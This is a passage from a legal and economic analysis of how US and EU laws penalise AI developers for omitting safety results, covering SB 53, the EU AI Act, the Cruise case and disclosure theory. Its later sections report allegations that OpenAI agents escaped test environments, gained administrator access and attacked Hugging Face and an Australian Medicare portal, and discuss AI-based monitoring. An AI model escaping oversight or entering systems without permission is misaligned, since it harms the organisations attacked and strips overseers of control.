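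The problem could grow as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. Outsiders also cannot easily check how much computing power a developer used. Kaplan added that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them would have thought the law covered models that it did not.

Earlier drafts partly addressed this problem. New York's original act covered some smaller models that developers had trained on the output of a frontier model. The July draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. The enacted version instead requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and leaves the decision to the legislature. A simple fix would be to cover the most capable models of every large frontier developer,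 regardless of how much computing power each model used.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing it. Claude models below the American threshold may well be above the European one.

Article 99(5) of the EU AI Act is one of two provisions that penalise incomplete information. It applies to anyone who gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or a body that certifies AI systems. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. The article does not require fault, but authorities consider intention and negligence when they set the amount.

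Providers of general-purpose models deal mainly with the European Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask them for documents they must keep and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must specify the information wanted and warn of the fines. A company that answers through its lawyers remains responsible if the answer is incomplete. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

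Article 99(5) plainly does not cover information that nobody requested. Article 101 is less clear. It penalises a provider that failed to comply with a request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Read alone, the quoted words could apply to a document that the provider sent without being asked. But the European Commission's non-binding summary mentions only requested information, and Article 91 ties the warning about fines to a request. The narrower reading, that Article 101 covers only requested information, is therefore more likely to prevail.

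Article 101 also lets the Commission fine these providers for breaching the act's other duties, some of which cover facts it never requested. Providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation that includes the results of a model's evaluation. If a model poses systemic risk, they must also assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents without undue delay. A provider that left bad results out of its documentation could therefore be fined for the omission itself. But the documentation normally stays with the provider until an authority asks for it, so the omission might go unnoticed for years.

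The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has refused. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each covered model around the time of its release, and to update the report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. They must also supplement their reports on unresolved serious incidents, which California and New York leave optional. The Commission takes signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine.

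The Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that year, did not change the wording of Article 101. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Proposals in Washington

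No federal statute yet imposes comparable duties on AI developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

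Any of these proposals would strengthen the law on false submissions even without a clause on accuracy, because section 1001 applies to statements made to a federal agency. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would also make materiality easier to prove, since the agency would have a decision to make. Pure omissions would still be criminal only where a specific rule required disclosure, so the list of required contents would matter more than a general call for honesty. Evaluators inside the company could find some omitted results themselves.

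The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Such commitments carry no penalty for omissions and are a poor basis for a legal duty to disclose. A company that lied to a federal agency about keeping its commitments could still violate section 1001.

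### The laws compared

| Law | What it penalises | Pure omissions | Fault | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Not covered | Good-faith exception, close to negligence | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, documents | Failing to publish or send a compliant document | Covered if the law requires a summary of the result | None required | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
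| RAISE Act, original text | False or materially misleading statements or omissions in required documents | Covered if the omission misleads | Knowing | New York attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same conduct as SB 53 | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to authorities | Covered only in a reply to a request | None required, but affects the fine | National authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
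| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incomplete information and breaches of providers' other duties | Covered in a reply, or where another article requires the information | Intentional or negligent | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Whether fines of this size are large enough to change a developer's behaviour is a separate question, taken up below.

### Nine evaluations out of twelve under the AI laws

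Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the model's nine reassuring cyberattack scores in a transparency report. California's attorney general would first have to show that the evaluations concerned catastrophic risk. This would be easy if the evaluations tested whether the model could carry out attacks by itself, but hard if they tested how well it helped human hackers.

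If the developer omitted the three alarming scores on purpose, the report would very probably be misleading, because readers would assume the nine scores were the full results, and the good-faith exception would not apply. If the people who wrote the report had never seen the three scores, the developer could argue good faith, but it would also have to show that publishing without checking for other results was reasonable. Even if it succeeded, the attorney general could still argue that the report was not a compliant document, and the writers' ignorance of the scores would be irrelevant. The developer's best defence would be that the three tests fell outside its framework. That defence looks weak, because the framework must describe how the developer assesses its thresholds, and the three scores exceeded one of them.

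The penalty could reach $1 million for the misleading statement and perhaps another $1 million for the defective report. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, so the attorney general might try to count each missing score separately.

The analysis in New York will be much the same from January 2027. Under the original text of New York's law, a company could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a deliberate omission, but honest authors would have had a strong defence, because the state would have had to show that the company acted knowingly.

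In the European Union, the result depends heavily on what the Commission asks for. If it requests all of the developer's cyberattack evaluations and receives nine of the twelve, the reply is incomplete, and a developer that kept no list of its tests would probably be negligent. The same reply to a national authority would fall under Article 99(5). If nobody requests the evaluations, the Commission would have to rely on the duty to keep full technical documentation, and it would first need a reason to suspect that three results were missing.

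If the model had been trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, neither American law would require the developer to report any of the twelve scores, but the European rules would still apply.

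## Cases in which AI companies were accused of withholding safety information

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, admitted in 2024 that it had given a federal agency a false report about a crash. In California, a watchdog group claims that OpenAI broke its own safety framework and misstated its compliance, which OpenAI disputes. The state is also suing OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about how it controls its AI agents. OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents behind the lawsuit. No court has ruled on either accusation.

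### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required operators of automated cars to report serious crashes within a day and update the report within ten days. Cruise's reports described the collision but did not mention that the car then dragged the pedestrian. The company also told journalists, accurately, that its car had braked aggressively to reduce the impact, but again left out the dragging.

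More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff planned to play a video of the crash at the briefings without describing it. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in some briefings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports also omitted the dragging, which the connection problems cannot explain. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive anyone.

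California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video. Three other authorities later penalised the company.

| Authority | Date | Main ground | Sanction |
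|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Misleading the commission by omission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, a corrective plan and extra reporting |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | False report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

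Prosecutors charged Cruise under section 1519 of Title 18, which punishes falsifying a record to obstruct or influence a federal investigation. They deferred the prosecution, as they had with Boeing. Cruise admitted the offence four months before *Thompson*. A company facing the same charge today would probably argue that its report was misleading but not false. Prosecutors could answer that the report was false in context, because NHTSA wanted to know what happened after the impact as well as before it.

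The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. At the time of the crash, Cruise was losing more than $700 million a quarter, or about $2.1 million every seven hours.

The suspension did much more damage. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December, the company dismissed nine senior managers, including the heads of its legal and government affairs teams, and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its workforce. Cruise never ran a driverless passenger service again. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them.

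It is unclear how much of these losses the omission caused. The DMV also thought the cars were unsafe, and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. When General Motors gave up on the service, it blamed growing competition and the expense of expanding. But the dismissals of the legal and government affairs chiefs suggest that Cruise's dealings with regulators did harm of their own. Even if the omission caused only 1% of a $1 billion loss, that would be nearly five times the fines.

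California could stop Cruise's cars because the company needed a permit to run them. The state does not require a permit to train or release a frontier model, so it has no equivalent power over frontier developers.

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. It argued that the company had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework and by misstating its compliance.

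OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model, which says the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

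The critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so it could protect what OpenAI said about compliance but not the missing safeguards. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI violated it by releasing the model without them, and an honest misreading would be no defence. The dispute would then be about what the framework means. OpenAI could argue, as Safavian did, that nobody should face a penalty under a rule too vague to give fair notice, but this argument is much weaker for a company that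 wrote the rule. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. The same reasoning fits a framework, even though it is not a contract.

If OpenAI relied on the good-faith exception to defend its claim that it had complied, it would need to show that it honestly held its interpretation and that the interpretation was reasonable. Ambiguity in the framework helps show reasonableness, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI read the framework that way before the release. The US Supreme Court separated these questions in a 2023 case about SuperValu and Safeway, two chains accused of overstating their usual drug prices when they billed the government. The chains argued that the phrase "usual and customary" was ambiguous. The Court held that whether the chains had knowingly submitted false claims under the False Claims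 Act depended on what they believed at the time, not on what a reasonable person might have believed.

The best evidence of whether OpenAI acted honestly would be its internal messages from before the release. If its staff had planned for the safeguards and dropped them when they threatened the launch date, a later appeal to ambiguity would not be in good faith. If they had always applied the narrower reading, the exception would probably protect the company. Unlike Cruise, OpenAI also published its interpretation alongside the model, so anyone could check it against the framework, which counts in its favour.

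Vague commitments still give a developer an advantage. A cautious lawyer would recommend promising "appropriate safeguards" rather than promising to run a named test and publish the score, because the vaguer promise is much harder to break. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 sets a low floor because a company may choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. California could reduce the advantage of vagueness by requiring developers to publish their interpretation of any disputed term before relying on that interpretation. The law already requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but OpenAI would say that it had clarified its framework without changing it.

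The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack in September 2026. The state subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees.

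The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it tested experimental models in secure environments and monitored them constantly. OpenAI allegedly left out or removed safeguards during testing, broke its own policies, and, in the weeks before the hack of Hugging Face, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

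The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The figure of 80 is probably among the firmer parts of the case because the state attributes it to OpenAI, but it does not measure how serious the incidents were. An agent that tried to open a blocked web page and one that broke into another company's servers might each count as one incident. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta as telling reporters that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", but nobody outside the company can yet tell how many of the others resembled it.

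The most direct accusation of omission is that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all of these incidents. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. If so, OpenAI disclosed the total number of incidents but withheld the facts needed to interpret it. OpenAI might fairly respond that the state sued about seven weeks after the first announced subpoena, leaving little time to collect records of 80 incidents, and that some of those records would reveal security flaws or other organisations' confidential data.

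An incomplete answer to a state subpoena rarely leads directly to a penalty. The attorney general normally has to ask a court to order the company to comply, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. The European Commission has a stronger power because it can fine a model provider for the incomplete answer itself.

#### Why the case rests on older laws

The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Under the "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of almost any other statute. Bonta could therefore rely on SB 53 without suing under that law's penalty section. LawAI, a research institute, expects the state to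 use the same approach to enforce another AI statute, which requires summaries of training data and has no penalty of its own. News reports of the lawsuit describe the unfair competition and nuisance claims without mentioning SB 53, so there is no public sign that it plays a large part in the case.

The older law has several advantages for the state. It has no good-faith exception, so OpenAI could be liable for a misleading assurance even if the people who gave it believed the monitoring worked. It applies to any risk, whereas SB 53's general ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk. It also lets a court order a company to change its practices and return money, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from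 the practices at issue.

California's Supreme Court has long read the "fraudulent" branch to include true statements that are likely to deceive. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), it let a case proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Pure omissions are harder to challenge, because a California appeals court held in *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006) that a company does not deceive anyone by failing to disclose a fact it had no duty to disclose. The state therefore has to identify what OpenAI said about its testing and show that the missing facts made it misleading, much as investors must under *Macquarie*. A claim of constant oversight would be a much better basis for this than a general promise to take safety seriously, because it can be checked against particular facts.

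"Monitoring" can also refer to oversight by people or by AI systems. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators have told Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI used AI monitors and described them as constant oversight, a court would have to decide whether the public would have understood that no person might be watching.

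The state could win its public nuisance claim even if every statement OpenAI made was accurate, because the claim concerns the danger of the tests. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a community or a large number of people. The state would have to persuade a judge that a risk of future hacking, together with the incidents so far, amounts to such an interference.

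How much OpenAI could owe depends heavily on how many misleading statements the state can prove and how widely OpenAI circulated them, because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the same law the state is using here and a related one on false advertising. The trial judge had charged $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations.

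#### OpenAI's reply and related lawsuits

OpenAI said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said that since the hack the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. The company also said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

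These disclosures are substantial, and some probably go beyond what SB 53 requires. They do not answer the allegation about the subpoenas, because reports that OpenAI chose to publish cannot show what it left out. If other laboratories had the same problem, that would matter little to the claim about earlier assurances but would help OpenAI more against the nuisance claim, where a court must judge whether its conduct was reasonable.

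A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December 2026. The state's claims remain allegations.

Four nonprofit groups brought a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive putting the chance that AI goes very badly at about 25%, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding danger, whereas these groups argue that the companies have admitted the danger and carried on. A company's lawyers could conclude that candour about risk gives plaintiffs evidence,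 which is a reason for the law to compel disclosure instead of relying on companies to volunteer it.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Its attorney general alleged that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to Action News Jax.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government did not hear about the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

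OpenAI may not have known about the breach for all of that time. According to California's complaint, the attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since the Hugging Face hack in July include some on foreign government health databases. If OpenAI discovered the Australian breach only when it searched its older records, it reported the breach less than three months after learning of it.

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell Australia sooner. Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and a breach with minor effects would probably fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but they go to European authorities, and the Act's definition also depends on serious harm.

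Australian law puts the duty to report a breach on the victim. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must report a breach of personal information it holds if serious harm is likely. A separate law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks on their own systems. Those rules rest on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who will never come forward. In this case, the company that owned the intruder could have reported the breach as soon as it found it, while the agency with the legal duty to report did not know about it. A legislature could fix this by requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, within a few days of discovering the intrusion and whether or not anyone was harmed.

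## Whether penalties for omission should deter: the theory

In economic theory, a company reports a bad result only if the expected penalty for omitting it exceeds the gain from omitting it. The expected penalty is the probability that a violation is detected and punished, multiplied by the size of the penalty. On plausible figures, US state fines are far too small to deter a large AI developer, and the European maximum is borderline. Larger penalties may also discourage a company from looking for bad results, because it must report whatever it finds.

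### The expected penalty for one omission

Suppose a hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual revenue. If it reports three alarming evaluation results, it will have to delay its new model by a month. The model would raise revenue by 10%, and half of that increase would be profit, so the delay would cost about $83 million in profit. The developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught and punished if it omits the results.

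| Penalty | Size | Time the developer needs to earn it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum state fine for a first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | $100,000 |
| European fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | 11 days | $60 million |

Both expected penalties are below $83 million, so the developer would profit from the omission. The $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The European fine would deter it if the chance of punishment rose above 14%, or if the delay cost less than $60 million.

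The developer's gain from omitting the results depends on what the regulator can do with them. California and New York do not require approval for a release, so the developer could publish the three scores and still release the model on time. It would gain less by omitting them, since it would avoid only the reaction of customers, journalists and legislators.

At $1 million per violation and a 10% chance of punishment, the state would need to prove about 830 violations for the expected penalty to match the $83 million gain. That is conceivable if every misleading communication counts separately, as under California's Unfair Competition Law, but not if the state can count only one report and three missing scores.

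Losing permission to operate is a much stronger threat. If a regulator suspended all of the developer's products for a month, the developer would lose about $833 million in profit at the same margin. A 10% chance of that loss roughly equals the gain from the omission, so the same chance of a longer suspension would deter the omission. But the developer also has to believe the regulator would impose the suspension. The FDA left Zolgensma on the market after AveXis's late disclosure, and a developer with a widely used model might expect similar treatment.

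Hiding a bad result can damage a developer's reputation without any action by the state, for example if an employee tells a journalist. But the developer would also lose some customers by reporting the result honestly, so only the additional loss from being caught hiding it acts as a deterrent.

The developer's own estimate of the risk also affects the calculation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled developers who are more optimistic than society about the harm their systems will do. Taxes on realised harm work poorly on such developers because they expect to pay little. The same is probably true of penalties for omission. A developer that dismisses its alarming scores as a fluke will not expect an accident to expose them, so it may put its chance of being caught well below 10%. Limited liability weakens the threat further because a company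 cannot pay more than it has, so a start-up with a dangerous model and little money would have little reason to fear a very large fine.

A penalty can reduce misreporting even if it doesn't make every company honest. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated companies that deploy AI systems and benefit from having them certified. With no penalty for misreporting, honesty was the company's best choice in 2% of 500 simulated cases. That rose to 38% with a penalty weight of one and 62% with a weight of two. The average gap between report and truth fell by about three-quarters. The simulated companies are idealised, and the scheme breaks down if the company, rather than someone independent, controls how outcomes are judged.

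### Why silence might give a company away

Penalties for omission would be unnecessary if staying silent harmed the submitter enough by itself. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys the work that followed.

Suppose five developers know how risky their own models are. On an agreed scale, the risks are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The developers can prove these figures but cannot fake them. If all five stay silent, a regulator who knows the range will treat each model as average, with a risk of 30. The developers at 10 and 20 can do better by disclosing. The remaining three now average 40, so the developer at 30 discloses too. That leaves an average of 45, so the developer at 40 also discloses. Only the developer at 50 is still silent, and the regulator can infer its model's risk from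 that silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, a regulator would only have to treat any missing result as bad news, and companies would disclose without being forced.

The argument depends on strong assumptions, several of which fit AI badly. Quality must have a single agreed measure, but AI risk has many dimensions and few agreed scales. Disclosure must also have no downside for the company, but details of an evaluation can reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could use. If disclosure does have a downside, only companies with results above some threshold will disclose.

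The audience must also draw the right conclusion from silence and be able to act on that conclusion. A Californian official may be very sceptical of a developer's report but cannot block the model's release. Customers can refuse to buy, but *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can attract users with signs of trustworthiness and models that flatter users, instead of evidence that users can check.

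Disclosure can also reduce demand for a whole industry's products. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. An AI developer with relatively safe agents might likewise not disclose how often they escape its control, because customers could conclude that no developer's agents are safe.

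### When silence could mean that nobody ran the test

Unravelling also assumes that everyone knows the company has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early if outsiders think the company may have no information, because a company with bad news can then pass for one with no news.

Suppose there are 100 developers, and 50 of them never tested their models. The other 50 did, and ten found each of the five risk levels above. The developers that found 10, 20 or 30 will disclose their results. The 20 that found 40 or 50 will stay silent, as will the 50 that never tested. The untested models have an average risk of 30 and the 20 undisclosed tested models average 45, so a regulator who works this out will put the risk of a silent developer's model at about 34. That estimate is unfairly high for the developers that never tested and far too low for those that found 50.

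If the regulator knew that only ten of the 100 had not tested, and the other 90 were spread evenly over the five levels, it would put the risk of a silent developer's model at about 43. Only tested developers at 50 would then stay silent. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon generalised this result in 1988, showing that a company discloses more bad news when outsiders are more confident that it has information.

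AI evaluations are unusually easy to hide in this way. A drug trial involves doctors, patients and hospitals who know that it took place, but a developer can run an evaluation on its own computers in an afternoon. A regulator who receives nine reassuring cyberattack scores cannot tell whether the developer ran nine tests or twelve. Scepticism helps little, because an honest developer that ran only nine tests cannot prove that it ran no others.

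*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) models a sender with this problem, who runs private experiments in sequence and can prove each result but cannot prove that it has disclosed them all. To reveal a result, the sender must also reveal every earlier one, but it can hide later ones. An AI regulator could impose a similar rule by requiring developers to number their evaluations and report them in order. A developer whose third test was alarming could not then report the fourth without it, but could still report only the first two and claim to have stopped there.

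*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) reports a finding by Kartik and colleagues that when concealment is costly, disclosure by one party makes disclosure more attractive to another. A penalty for omission makes concealment costly, so it might work better on a developer whose model an outside evaluator has also tested, if the evaluator is free to publish.

### How a duty to report can reduce testing

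The most serious objection to punishing omissions is that a company can avoid having bad results by not running tests. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that cuts back its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. Three economic models explain how this could happen, but their conclusions differ on how much it matters.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, assumed that testing is free. Without a duty to disclose, buyers know that any seller could have tested, so they treat silence as bad news. The seller therefore tests and discloses. Under a duty to disclose, buyers assume that a silent seller has not tested, because it would have had to publish the result. The seller can therefore choose not to test without making buyers suspicious.

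Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the duty. Sellers investigate less when they must disclose, but in his model they would otherwise investigate too much. Suppose a house is worth $100,000 if the ground beneath it is dry and $60,000 if it is wet, with equal chances of each. If the seller must disclose a survey, it will raise the price from $80,000 to $100,000 half the time and lower it to $60,000 the other half. On average the seller gains nothing, so a survey is worth paying for only if somebody can use the information, for instance to drain the ground. If the seller may hide bad news, a survey can be profitable even when nobody can use the information.

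Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied companies that can pay to test how much harm their products do. Let *h* be the expected harm from a product and π(*h*) the profit the company makes when buyers expect that harm. If the company must disclose what it learns, the value of testing is E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]), which is its average profit when buyers know the test result minus its profit when they assume average harm. If it may stay silent, it discloses *h* only when *h* is lower than *s*, the harm that buyers expect from a silent company. The value of testing is then the average of π(*h*) − π(*s*) over all results, with withheld results counted as zero.

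An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose that harm *h* is either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and that profit is (10 − *h*)² million dollars. If half of all companies test when silence is allowed, buyers will expect a harm of 6 from a silent company.

| Profit in millions of dollars | Must disclose | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and finds low harm | 64 | 64 |
| Tests and finds high harm | 4 | 16 |
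| Average if it tests | 34 | 40 |
| Does not test | 25 | 16 |
| Value of testing | 9 | 24 |

The duty to disclose makes testing less valuable to a company because the company can no longer hide a finding of high harm, and no longer attracts suspicion if it hasn't tested. If a test costs between $9 million and $24 million, the company will run it only if it is allowed to withhold the result.

In this example the information is worth $18 million to society. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when demand is a straight line, as it is here, the value to society is twice the value to a company that must disclose. A duty to disclose therefore causes too little testing, while letting companies stay silent causes slightly too much. Either rule can be better overall, depending on the figures.

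The social benefit of the extra tests matters less to a safety regulator. Companies that are allowed to stay silent reveal more good news, so more people buy products that turn out to be safe. But these companies still hide bad news and, in the theoretical model, keep selling the product. A regulator that wants to find dangerous AI models gains little from additional reassuring results.

The objection is more persuasive if the company can act on bad results without reporting them. A developer might discover that its model helps people make weapons, fix the problem and tell nobody. If a duty to report deterred it from running the test, the fault would remain. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, find that voluntary disclosure looks better when the seller can act on what it learns before the sale. They also find that when sellers already have some idea of what an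 investigation will show, and the information is useful mainly for repairs, a duty to disclose can lead sellers of good assets to investigate needlessly while sellers of bad ones avoid investigating. An AI developer worried by how its model behaved in training would have the most reason to skip the formal evaluation.

The legal default can further discourage testing. If a developer may legally release a model without testing it, a test whose results it must report might stop the release and gives it no legal permission it lacked. The developer has more reason to test if the law forbids releasing untested models, because it then can't bring the model to market without testing it.

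Strict liability for harm would give companies another reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell find that when companies must compensate every victim, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because buyers no longer care about the risk and companies want to know their own costs. But this assumes that the company can pay, and it could not pay in full for a catastrophe that caused more damage than the company was worth.

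### Requiring, registering and recording the tests

All these models let the company decide whether to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, requiring disclosure would be desirable and would not reduce testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

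That doubt applies strongly to AI, since a list of required tests could be out of date within months. This is a reason to let a regulator revise the list rather than leave testing to developers. Even an imperfect list would stop a company from skipping the most obvious tests.

Guerreiro and colleagues provide some formal support for compulsory testing. In their model, a regulator can first restrict the release of a risky AI system to a limited number of users, and use the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the system's withdrawal. This produces the best outcome for society even if the regulator does not know how optimistic the developer is. However, they assume that the test results are public, so their model supports requiring tests but does not show how to stop developers from hiding the results.

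The regulator must also choose the tests and the pass marks carefully. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz argue in *Test Design* that when sellers choose the test, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to be the most common kind, and that society would benefit from a higher standard. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that companies can game some apparently sensible requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users, by randomising.

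Advance registration deals with the problem that Dye identified. Before running an evaluation, the developer would tell the regulator which model it will test, how, how many times, and what score it would consider alarming. If no result followed, the regulator would know that one was missing. It could no longer mistake the developer for a company that had never tested, so it could again hold the developer's silence against it. If the developer had registered all twelve cyberattack evaluations and reported only nine scores, the regulator would know to ask about the other three.

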